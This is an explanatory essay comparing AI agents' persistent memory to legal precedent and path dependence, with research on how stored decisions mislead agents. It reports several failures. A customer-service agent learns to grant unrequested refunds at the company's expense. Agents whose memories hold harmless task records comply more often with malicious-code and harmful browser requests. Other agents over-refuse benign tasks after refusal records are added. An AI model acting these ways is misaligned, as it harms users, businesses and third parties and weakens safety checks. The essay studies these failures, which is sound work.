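# How AI agents with persistent memory should revise bad precedents they have set with users

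## Agent memory and legal precedent in outline

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to carry out a task over many steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a web search or an accounting package, and uses the results to choose its next step. Without memory, it begins each session with no record of earlier ones. Developers therefore give many agents persistent memory, which is information that the agent stores outside the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and can retrieve in later sessions.

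An agent with persistent memory can treat an earlier decision as a precedent, which is a reason to decide similar cases the same way, as courts do. This is usually useful, since the user does not have to explain the same thing twice and can predict what the agent will do. But the agent may also keep following a bad precedent, one that was wrong from the start or no longer fits. Common-law judges have developed a vocabulary for this problem over centuries, while builders of agents have only had a few years to work on it.

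### How an agent remembers

The word "memory" is slightly misleading because talking to a model almost never changes the model itself, as Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen. The application around the model keeps notes and supplies them to the model later. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) call the information in a model's weights "implicit memory" and distinguish it from external stores that a system can search and update. An agent's precedents sit in the external store, where someone can find and change them.

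Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as two lines:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, R(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

*M*ₜ₊₁ = U(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

In the first line, *x* is the input at step *t*, such as a user's message or the output of a tool. The function R selects the parts of the memory *M* that are relevant to *x*, and the model π chooses an action *a* given its current goals *g*. In the second line, U updates the memory with what has just happened, including the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. The agent's actions determine what it records, which in turn shapes its later actions, so one bad entry can, in Du's phrase, "pollute the store for many steps downstream".

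In practice the cycle has four stages, and the first is writing. An agent that stores every exchange word for word fills its memory with greetings and repeated confirmations, which get in the way later. Du recommends filtering these out, merging duplicates, and tagging each record with its time, source and confidence. The source tag links a memory back to the event or message it came from, which is called its provenance. Some developers set a fixed rule for what to store, such as a summary every so many turns. Others let the model decide by calling a "save" function, and a few train the choice by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards.

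Next, the agent consolidates several records into one general statement. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and an agent might derive "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Three corrections are decent evidence for that. Few systems consolidate records well. Most depend on a developer's explicit rules or on a periodic summary by the model, and Du considers both fragile and hard to validate.

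When a new request comes in, the agent retrieves relevant records from memory. A common method turns each record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the records nearest to the request. Similar records are often useful, but not always. A user who asks "why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question.

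The last stage is placing the retrieved text in the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. A memory can affect a decision only when it is in the window, where other text can reduce its influence. Models recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material at either end, so a record can be in the window and still have no effect.

### What the memory holds

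Raw records are the simplest kind of content. They include messages, tool calls, dated corrections, and any notes the agent keeps of what it decided in a particular case, with or without its reasons. Derived rules are general statements that the agent infers from such records, like the one about date formats. Researchers often borrow terms from psychology, calling raw records episodic memory, derived rules semantic memory, and reusable workflows and skills procedural memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, recommends these terms only as design vocabulary and warns against taking them as evidence that a machine's memory works like a person's. It also traces many memory failures to systems that merge the different types into a single store or summary.

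Some experimental evidence supports keeping records of past episodes separate from the abstractions drawn from them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents often benefit from individual past episodes but do not reliably turn them into stable, reusable abstractions. In a test built on the ARC-AGI puzzles, agents that could choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating their records kept the raw episodes by default, and they did better than agents that had to consolidate. Puzzles are very different from a user's habits, so the result is only a warning about what might happen with user memories. The paper also does not recommend keeping every episode forever, since histories grow without limit and an agent eventually needs some abstraction to use them.

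User preferences, the remaining kind, overlap with the other two. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about memory in ChatGPT, lists three forms of preference: an instruction about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), a personal constraint ("I'm vegetarian"), and an implicit preference, as when someone who lives near San Francisco probably wants local suggestions. The user states the first two, but the system infers the third, which makes it a derived rule. Du would rank a user's statement above an agent's inference where the two conflict. That is sensible, but it requires the store to record provenance, because the wording doesn't distinguish the two once both are saved as a short sentence beginning "user prefers".

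### Who writes the memory, and must the model obey it?

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two sets of notes used by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user writes one set, in files named CLAUDE.md, to give standing instructions such as "run the tests before committing". Claude writes the other, called auto memory, and decides what to keep. It sorts these notes into four types: facts about the user, feedback, the state of the project, and pointers to outside information. The feedback type covers the user's corrections and the approaches the user confirms, so it is the closest thing in the product to a record of precedents. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads an index of the auto memory notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and Claude opens the detailed files when it needs them. The user can read, edit or delete all of these notes as plain text.

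Claude treats both sets of notes as "context, not enforced configuration", so neither binds it. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a user has to write a hook (a script that runs at a fixed point) or change the permission settings. Anthropic warns that if two rules in the CLAUDE.md files contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

ChatGPT has moved further from notes that the user asks for. Its first memory feature, in April 2024, saved items during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Since 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has also drawn on many past chats to build a picture of the user. The 2026 version updates that picture over time, so the July trip is later recorded as one the user has taken. Users can read and correct a summary. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*,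 the summary may leave things out, and ChatGPT determines which remembered information is relevant to a given answer. The page separates memory from custom instructions, which it describes as "direct guidance" from the user.

So in both products the model writes much of its own memory, and a remembered preference isn't guaranteed to affect what the model does. The model may overlook a good note when it matters, or follow a bad one for months. The weight a note gets depends on its wording and on what else is in the context window.

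### How a court uses precedent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* starts from a contrast between how people and courts treat past decisions. People do not usually feel bound by their own past decisions, but use them as a shortcut and reopen the question when they have doubts. A court often has to follow an earlier decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong. This doctrine is called stare decisis, "standing by things decided". In the modern common law (the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries), even decisions that misapplied the law of their day are binding until a court with the power to overrule them does so. Judges justify this mainly by the need for consistency and predictability.

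How strongly a precedent binds depends on which court set it. Neuberger (2016) sets out the rules for England and Wales in *Willers v Joyce*, a UK Supreme Court judgment. Junior courts must follow senior courts on points of law, so a High Court judge follows the Court of Appeal, and the Court of Appeal follows the Supreme Court. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own decisions, unless two of them conflict, one is inconsistent with a decision of the top court, or the earlier judges decided *per incuriam*, which roughly means that they overlooked an authority that should have governed the case. The House of Lords, the top court until 2009, treated its own decisions as binding until 1966, when it announced that it would treat them as normally binding but depart from them "when it appears right to do so".

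Lawyers call a higher court's decisions vertical precedent for the courts below it, and a court's own past decisions horizontal precedent. Vertical precedent is stronger because, as the law professor Richard Re explains in *Precedent's Unfulfilled Promise* (Judicature, 2019), a lower court cannot overrule a higher one. Instructions from an agent's user, or from the company that runs it, are roughly like vertical precedent, while the agent's own earlier decisions, and the rules it derived from them, are roughly like horizontal precedent. The analogy is loose because no constitution or practice statement has made an agent's past decisions binding on it. By default, the agent is more like a person who may change their mind than like the Court of Appeal, which is generally bound by its own decisions.

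The only part of a judgment that binds later courts is the holding, which is the outcome together with the facts and reasons it rested on. Other remarks in the judgment are called *obiter dicta*. Holdings can be hard to identify because judges rarely state them and leave later courts to work them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a court that held a manufacturer liable after a woman fell ill from drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The holding could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Courts also disagree on the test for a holding. According to Tyler's *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, most courts count a statement as a holding only if the outcome depended on it, while several American courts include any ruling that expressly resolves an issue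 in the case.

A judge who would rather not apply a precedent has three main options. Distinguishing means declining to apply it to a new case because the case differs in a way that matters. Narrowing means keeping the precedent but reading it to cover fewer cases than it could. Overruling means declaring that it no longer binds and replacing it. *Narrowing Precedent in the Supreme Court* (Re, 2014) adds the opposite move, extending, in which a court applies a precedent to a case that the best reading of it does not cover. Agents are prone to extending precedents and can do so without any visible sign.

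### The missing receipt

In a hypothetical case, a freelancer keeps accounts using a bookkeeping assistant with persistent memory. One spring evening, a few hours before a deadline, the freelancer wants to deduct a small taxi fare but cannot find the receipt. The assistant allows the claim, then stores the line "user does not want to be asked for receipts". The next time an expense comes up, the assistant retrieves that line and does not ask for a receipt. By autumn it has stopped asking for receipts altogether, even for a new laptop, and each month without a question makes the practice look more settled.

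The decision that evening concerned one small sum, a deadline and a missing receipt. It may or may not have been a reasonable indulgence, but the stored line leaves out all three facts and records a wish the freelancer never expressed. In Re's terms, the assistant extended a narrow precedent to every purchase in the books when it wrote the line, before any second case arose. Loomba and Leong describe a similar error, also hypothetical, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery to suit a friend who loves sponge cake, and the system concludes that the user is no longer allergic.

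If the assistant carries on, it follows a bad precedent, which is the first of two opposite failures. The freelancer may not discover the mistake until someone asks to see the receipts.

The opposite failure is to change settled practice without cause. Suppose that in January the same freelancer and the assistant agreed to book software subscriptions as office costs. In October the assistant reconsiders, finds another category slightly better, and switches. Either category was acceptable, but now the year's figures do not match and the freelancer does not know why. An agent can also lose a settled practice without deciding to. Du describes an assistant that repeatedly condenses its history until the summary omits an instruction from the first day, "never call the production database directly". The assistant then calls the database.

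Courts recognize both dangers. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, describes the Supreme Court as trying to keep the law stable enough for people to rely on while still correcting decisions that rest on faulty reasoning or outdated facts. Neuberger recalls that in England the top court may not abandon a precedent merely because a later panel of judges sees the law differently: "there has to be something more". Guarding against one danger tends to make the other more likely. An assistant that reopens every stored decision whenever a new expense arrives would soon catch the note about receipts, but it would also ask the freelancer every month where the software subscriptions go.

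## How one decision becomes a settled pattern

The bookkeeping assistant excused one missing receipt in spring and had stopped asking for receipts by autumn, although neither it nor the freelancer chose that as a policy. Social scientists call this path dependence, a process in which earlier steps make some later outcomes more likely than others.

The width of railway track is a standard example. The economic historian Puffert recounts that the engineer George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and kept it when he built some of the first modern railways. Most engineers since then have favored wider track, but each new line had to connect with its neighbors, so companies went on building to a width that dated from horse-drawn coal carts. More than half of the world's railway routes now use that gauge.

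### Path dependence in case law

*Path Dependence in the Law* (Hathaway, 2001) argues that stare decisis makes the common law path-dependent by design, since each decision rests on earlier ones and limits later ones. It distinguishes three kinds of path dependence, which are increasing returns (from economics), evolutionary (from biology) and sequencing (from rational choice theory, the study of how people with given preferences choose between options). Each has a rough counterpart in an agent's memory.

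Increasing returns means that the more often people take an option, the more they benefit from taking it again. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) summarizes how this works for judges, who spend less effort and get more precise results by following an earlier decision than by starting from scratch. An agent saves effort in the same way, because retrieving "user does not want to be asked for receipts" is quicker than working out whether a laptop needs one. If the agent also stores each new decision, its next search can find one more lax record. Meanwhile, the freelancer stops keeping receipts because the agent never asks for them, and a later request for one becomes a nuisance.

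The evolutionary kind is named after a theory in biology that species change little for long periods and then a lot in a short burst. Hathaway sees the same pattern in case law, where rules adapt more slowly than society, creating what the article calls "a perpetual lag". Roe (1996), in *Chaos and Evolution in Law and Economics*, adds that slow-changing institutions can preserve solutions to problems that no longer matter. Memory stores easily do the same. Suppose a user asks for short answers while working from a phone on a train commute. Two years later, the user works from home at a large screen, but the answers are still short. The note stays unchanged until the user complains, and then every answer changes at once.

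Sequencing path dependence arises when the order of choices affects the result. A committee that votes on three options two at a time can end up with a different winner if it starts with a different pair. Courts have limited control over this order because they depend on litigants to bring cases, and the case that arrives first shapes the law for the next. An agent has even less control, since it takes requests as they come. If the freelancer had bought the laptop before taking the taxi, the assistant would probably have asked for the laptop receipt and noted that the freelancer keeps receipts. The lost taxi receipt would then have looked like an exception, and the assistant could have formed the opposite habit.

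All three kinds can occur in one case, but they need different repairs. Deleting an outdated preference ends a lag but doesn't bring back receipts that the freelancer has thrown away. Repair also depends on what else was built on the old decision. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* (Bell, 2013) argues that how far a legal rule can be changed depends on how "embedded" it is, meaning how many other parts of the law depend on it. A lone note about receipts is easy to delete, but if the assistant has already used it to build a monthly workflow and a summary of the user's habits, those can re-create the error after the note is gone.

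Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing stare decisis where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. Hathaway points out that this modest proposal would also justify some existing practice, since judges already rely on some categories of precedent less than others. An agent's designer could reason similarly. A habit about date formats does little harm if it is wrong and is easy to reverse, so the agent can follow it without much thought. The agent should reconsider a habit about tax records more often.

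Sourgens defends path dependence, including the lag, arguing that the law needs time to absorb social change in an orderly way and that property owners need to be able to plan. An economic model in *Stare Decisis* (Fernandez and Ponzetto, 2010) offers some support for slow change. In the model, case law tends to improve in small steps because judges must argue that their decisions fit precedent, and large departures are harder to argue for. An agent's user also needs predictability, so that part of the defense applies to agents. But there is less reason to expect gradual improvement from an agent, because that improvement relies on judges who write down reasons and a succession of courts that reconsider them, whereas an agent can reuse a one-line note without giving any reason.

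### Does a lasting habit show that something went wrong?

In *Path Dependence*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) object that writers on the subject are too quick to conclude that a lasting pattern is a bad one. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left on a whim and does so for life. The freelancer's practice of booking software subscriptions as office costs belongs here. In the second, the choice made sense given what people knew, but it turns out worse than an alternative and is costly to change. People may regret it, but they did not act inefficiently. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only the third degree a failure, because the bad outcome was "remediable", meaning that a better arrangement was feasible, even after counting the cost of switching, and people did not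 adopt it.

Liebowitz and Margolis think that markets seldom get stuck with an inferior technology. Their main target is an example by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people choose in turn between technologies A and B. The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. Both payoffs rise with use, but B's rises faster. After 100 adoptions, A's payoff would be 20 and B's would be 34, yet nobody ever has a reason to be the first to pick B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that real people can look ahead. If B has an owner, the owner can sell it cheaply to early adopters and recover the money later. Buyers who expect a hundred others to join them can also choose B from the start.

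They are just as skeptical about the most famous real case, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survives even though the rival Dvorak layout is much faster. They found that most of the evidence for the Dvorak layout's superiority goes back to August Dvorak, who also supervised the US Navy study that people often cite for it.

Puffert answers that the interesting cases are those where people could not look ahead, because nobody knew the later payoffs when the choice mattered. In Arthur's example, buyers and sellers may all believe that A will stay better. Puffert also thinks the two camps are partly asking different questions. Liebowitz and Margolis want to know whether markets fail, while their opponents mostly want to know how past events lead to one outcome among several.

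The objection is a good one for anyone assessing an agent. Fifty identical decisions in a row aren't enough to show that a precedent is bad. The assessor also has to show that a better decision was available and that switching would be worth the disruption.

There is less reason to be optimistic about self-correction in an agent's memory than in a market. In a market, someone can make money by noticing a mistake and fixing it, but the user who would gain from correcting an agent's pattern may not know it exists. The freelancer, for example, could easily miss that the agent isn't asking a question. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves are "less sanguine" about law than about markets, because law builds on earlier law and is less able to make the jumps that let markets escape a bad path. An agent that bases its decisions on its own earlier ones is in a similar position.

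But memory is much easier to change than law, at least where the user can see and edit it. Many bad precedents are therefore remediable, which makes them failures by Liebowitz and Margolis's own test. Delay also matters. In May, deleting the note about receipts would have taken a few seconds and saved every later receipt. By November, the assistant can still start asking about new purchases, but the freelancer may have lost some of the earlier receipts for good.

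### A memory store as an urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model that shows how much difference an early decision can make. The urn starts with two balls of different colors. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same color, and repeats. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) uses this model and several variants to distinguish different ways in which history can matter.

In a memory store, records of past decisions take the place of the balls. The store starts with one lax record, in which the agent did not ask for a receipt, and one strict record, in which it did. The agent has no preference of its own about receipts. For each new expense, it picks a record at random, makes the same decision, and stores the result as a new record.

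The first decision is equally likely to go either way. If it is lax, two of the three records are now lax. A store with lax share *s* produces another lax record with probability *s*, so the expected lax share stays constant from any point on. That first lax decision therefore raises the expected long-run lax share from 1/2 to 2/3, or by about 17 percentage points. Once the store has grown to 100 records, half of them lax, one more lax decision makes it 51 out of 101, an increase of about half a percentage point. In general, a lax decision in a store of *n* records adds (1 − *s*)/(*n* + 1) to the share. The first decision has more than thirty times the effect of the later one only because the store was smaller when it was made.

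These are averages, and individual stores vary widely. If a store starts with one lax and one strict record, its long-run share of lax records is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. By chance alone, 10% of stores will end up more than 90% lax, rising to 19% among stores whose first decision is lax.

In the Pólya urn, the number of lax and strict decisions matters but their order does not. Three lax decisions followed by a strict one leave the same store as a strict one followed by three lax ones. Page calls this "phat dependence", rearranging the letters of "path". The urn therefore illustrates increasing returns but cannot represent the sequencing problem, in which the result depends on whether the taxi or the laptop comes first. Page also shows that feedback can work against a habit. If every draw adds a ball of the opposite color, the urn always returns to half and half, whatever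 happened early on. A user who objected after every decision, lax or strict, would have roughly this effect.

Agents usually retrieve several records at a time. Suppose the agent retrieves three and goes with the majority. The chance that all three are lax is *s*³, and the chance that exactly two are is 3*s*²(1 − *s*). Adding these gives the chance of a lax decision:

3*s*² − 2*s*³

When 60% of the stored records are lax, the next decision is lax about 65% of the time. When 80% are lax, it is lax about 90% of the time. The majority now gets more than its share of new records, so its share tends to grow. Ignoring chance, a store with 6 lax records out of 10 would be about 77% lax by the 100th record and 95% lax by the 1,000th. If strict records had started in the majority, they would have taken over in the same way. One side eventually dominates, and chance in the first few cases largely determines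 which one.

An agent that usually copies one random record might decide one case in ten afresh, and always correctly, which here means asking for the receipt. If it leaves the old records in place, then with *n* records stored, each new case multiplies the expected lax share by 1 − 0.1/(*n* + 1). Between the 10th record and the 100th, the share falls by only about a fifth, for example from 60% to 48%. It falls by another fifth by the 1,000th record. The store would have to grow about a thousandfold to halve the lax share.

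Progress is slow because a correct decision adds only one record to a store that still contains all the wrong ones. If the store could hold only ten records, and each new record replaced an old one at random, the same ninety cases would lower the expected lax share from 60% to about 24%. This is an example of a general theorem, cited by Page, that history stops mattering in the long run if a process has a finite number of possible states, its rules do not change, and it can get from any state to any other. A store that grows forever does not meet the first condition. Page also warns that even for a finite system, the long run may be too long to matter in practice.

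Following the majority makes correction even harder. If the agent follows the majority of three past decisions in nine cases out of ten and decides the tenth correctly, the chance of a lax decision is 0.9(3*s*² − 2*s*³), where *s* is the lax share of the store. This equals *s* when the store is two-thirds or five-sixths lax. A large store that is more than two-thirds lax tends to settle at five-sixths. This stops happening if the agent decides more than one case in nine afresh. Deciding a tenth of cases afresh might therefore leave the habit in place, but an eighth would eventually end it.

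The exact thresholds are specific to the model, which draws records at random. Real agents search for similar records and use some judgment about what they find. Experiments are needed to show whether they copy their records closely enough for any of this to matter.

### Agents that copy their own mistakes

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested three agents. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicts the path a self-driving car should take, and the third identifies types of attack from network traffic data. They gave each agent 100 or 180 worked examples as its starting memory, then 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. For each task, the agent retrieved the one, three or four most similar past cases and used them as examples.

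The researchers compared four rules for what to store. Under the first, the memory never changed. Under the second, the agent stored everything it did. Under the third, it stored only results that a language model judged good. Under the fourth, it stored only results that matched the known correct answer closely enough, which stood in for careful human review. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which each agent succeeded.

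| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| What matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents. The health-records agent ended with more than 2,400 records and did worse than with only its original 100. With strict selection, its success rate more than doubled. The choice of policy barely affected the network agent's performance, so the effect varies a lot with the task.

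Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the one in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the old output too. This is the copying step of the urn. It helps when the old output was right, but otherwise the agent may repeat the error and store the repetition for use in later tasks, which they call error propagation.

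To isolate the effect of the agent's own past errors, researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved cases but replaced its past outputs with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, or let a model choose what to store, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on. With strict selection the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own outputs. The researchers also put errors into the starting memory and prevented the agent from adding to it. Performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, so bad records can do harm even before the agent copies them back into memory.

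A record with no visible fault can still mislead an agent if the past case seems similar to the new one but is a poor guide to it. Xiong and colleagues call reusing such a record misaligned experience replay. They tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because useful examples were deleted. The July 2026 version of their paper points out that results on later tasks can show the quality of the records used for them, without extra labeling.

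Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the success rates are little guide to what agents could do in late 2026. The pattern of copying also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, stronger models that are now also old. The results are harder to apply for a more important reason, which is that these tasks have correct answers. An agent that works with users can't look up whether a freelancer really wanted to skip receipts, so it cannot have the strict filter in the bottom row of the table. Its filter would be more like a model's opinion. Filtering that way helped one of the three agents a great deal, made almost no difference to another, and left the driving agent worse off than it was with a memory that never changed.

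### Learning the wrong lesson from a good rating

In the experiments on copying, the stored mistakes were failed attempts at a task. An agent can also go wrong by repeating something that seemed to succeed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service agent that remembers how past customers rated it. Customers who got refunds gave high ratings, so the agent begins to offer refunds to people who have not asked for them, at the company's expense.

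Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases of this sort, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request for which the previously successful action was a bad choice. In one medical case, the agent had done well by reassuring people and suggesting deep breaths, and it again suggested deep breaths to a new user who had been shot. Across seven models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business in about 72% of cases on average. Without the memories, they never did.

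Because the researchers designed the histories to point the wrong way, these figures measure how easily a misleading record can sway an agent, not how often such records build up in ordinary use. The seven models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all date from 2025 and have since been surpassed. More capable models were not reliably less susceptible. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible despite its strength elsewhere, while GPT-5 was the least.

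The researchers also let a history develop by itself. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable at first, then deteriorated suddenly at round 60. The change appears, from the logs, to have started with a refund the agent granted between rounds 50 and 60 to a customer with an unreasonable request. The agent received a high rating for it and then associated refunds in general with good ratings.

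As with the taxi receipt, one indulgent decision seems to have become a policy. In the Pólya urn, a decision made after fifty others hardly matters, but the service agent drew a general lesson from the episode, and a lesson can affect every later case at once. A late decision can therefore be as dangerous as an early one if the agent draws a general lesson from it. The evidence for the timing is thin, though, because Shao and colleagues describe a single agent in a single setting, with only ten test requests at each checkpoint, so each request moves the rate by ten percentage points.

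### Harmless memories can make an agent less careful

The same paper contains a more puzzling result. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a standard set of harmless software repairs three times and write down the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write malicious code, with its notes in the context window. The agent's refusal rate for such requests fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% afterwards, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

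Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several sizes of Qwen3. Their agents built up memories from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful requests on three safety tests. In all 21 combinations of model and test, the agent carried out more of the harmful requests with the memories than without them. Some of the increases were only two or three points, and any one of those could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for increases in all 21 combinations.

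A longer prompt alone can make a model perform worse, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the system instructions (the standing directions for how the agent should behave) to keep the total length the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
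|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length explains very little of the change, so the content of the memories must explain most of it. Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. In most, the memory had supplied a procedure. Some procedures, such as how to light something in a household, were harmless where the agent learned them but dangerous in the new setting. Others were completely generic, along the lines of "open this, then place that there". A smaller group of memories had only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed.

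Their explanation is that a store of completed tasks contains many examples of going ahead and none of declining. No single record is a bad precedent, but together they set a precedent for acting, which the agent extends to requests where it should have stopped. Two other findings fit this explanation. Retrieving more records per task made GPT-4o less safe, although each record was harmless. And when the agents kept adding to their memories as they worked, the harm appeared early and persisted, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

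This result is worrying because someone who reviews a memory store one entry at a time could approve every record and still end up with an agent that is too willing to act. The effect was smaller in absolute terms for the more cautious models, at least on BrowserART, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 went up by five points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by sixteen. These are again models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for a current agent, but the direction of the effect is a reason to test one with its memory switched on.

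Shao and colleagues tried telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently based on the current situation. In legal terms, the memories were no longer binding precedent. Refusals by the coding agent rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases about misleading ratings, the average rate of bad decisions fell from about 72% to 51%. So the instruction helped, but the agents still followed their records to a considerable extent.

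Another idea is to store refusals as well as completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested it by mixing harmful requests into the tasks the agents learned from. When an agent's memory contained only cases where it had complied with those requests, the agent became steadily less safe. Adding records of refusals largely stopped the decline, even when the records of compliance remained. But the agent also began to fail at more of its harmless tasks, apparently because it applied the precedent of refusing too broadly, as it had the precedent of complying.

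## Recording a decision and setting its weight

Since stored decisions can lead an agent astray, a builder needs a reason to let them count at all before choosing what to store.

### Why a past decision should count

Lawyers usually defend stare decisis on the grounds that it treats like cases alike, lets people predict what courts will do, saves work, and restrains judges. Some of these reasons apply more strongly than others to an agent with one user.

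Equal treatment matters least here. If a court excuses one taxpayer's missing receipt and penalizes another's, the second taxpayer has a grievance. The freelancer can't have that grievance, because the assistant has no other users. Equal treatment matters more when the assistant's decisions affect other people. If the assistant also sends out invoices and waives a late fee for one client, another client in the same position could fairly ask for the same.

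Predictability matters most. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1932 that it is usually more important to settle a rule than to settle it correctly. This applies to the software subscriptions, since either category would work if the agent used it consistently. But people can plan only around decisions they know about. The freelancer agreed to the category for subscriptions but never saw the note about receipts. A decision that the user saw or agreed to therefore deserves more weight than one the agent made silently.

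Courts follow precedent partly to save work. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1921 that judges could hardly cope if every case reopened every past decision. A language model can reconsider a question in seconds, so saving its own labor is a weak reason to follow an old answer. Saving the user's time is a better reason, and it justifies storing the user's replies to the agent's questions, but not necessarily conclusions the agent could work out again.

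The last ground for following precedent is restraint. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's view that a system of precedent makes judges sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. An agent could benefit from some of this discipline, because the same model may answer the same question differently on different days. But an agent writes its own precedents, so one lax decision weakens the restraint on the next. For example, the customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds was faithfully following its record. Most of the restraint on an agent therefore has to come from its user and operator.

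### Where the comparison with courts fails

In court, the party who stands to lose by a precedent will usually pay a lawyer to argue that it is wrong or does not apply. But when the assistant skipped the taxi receipt, the user was glad, and the tax office, which might have objected, was not part of the conversation.

The losing party in a court case can often appeal, but nobody reviews an agent's decision unless the user notices it. Judges also publish their reasons, while an agent's reasons may be lost or survive only in a transcript that nobody reads.

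The agent also judges its own past conduct. Appeals courts do this too, but their judges change, and a new panel may see what the old one missed. An agent that still runs on the same model will probably miss the same things again. A new model is a little like a new judge, but it may inherit a one-line note with no description of the case.

An agent's decisions deserve less weight than a court's, because courts earn that weight partly through checks that the agent lacks. A good record can make up for some of these missing checks by showing a later reader what happened and who made the decision.

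### Models as judges

Caputo is more optimistic about the comparison. In Caputo's view, alignment (the work of making AI systems act on human values) has the same structure as jurisprudence (the theory of how judges should decide cases). People in both fields write instructions for a powerful decision-maker who will face situations nobody foresaw.

A rule's wording cannot settle every situation. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or an ambulance responding to a heart attack. Hart argued that a rule has a settled core and an uncertain edge, and that decisions about particular cases gradually clarify how the rule applies at the edge. A rule such as "ask for receipts" is also uncertain in some cases, such as when a parking meter doesn't print them.

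In Caputo's comparison of models to judges, the precedents are mostly the model's training data. Records in persistent memory are in some ways closer to legal precedents, since a stored decision can have a date and a set of facts, and someone can look it up and overrule it. But Caputo also describes a difference that weakens the comparison. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a judge's reading of past cases must fit them and also show them in their best moral light. An agent that retrieves similar records and continues the pattern does only the first, so if most of the records are lax, the decision that fits them best will be lax too.

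Some researchers have tried to use cases directly to align models. As Caputo describes this work, they start from a few seed cases, and experts name a feature that may matter, such as a user's age when the question is whether an internet service needs safeguards. A language model writes versions of each case with different ages, and people decide the right outcome for each. A model that learns from these decisions should then learn at what age the answer changes. The approach draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who points out that people can agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reason. This suits an agent's user well, since the freelancer can approve a deduction without having a general rule about receipts.

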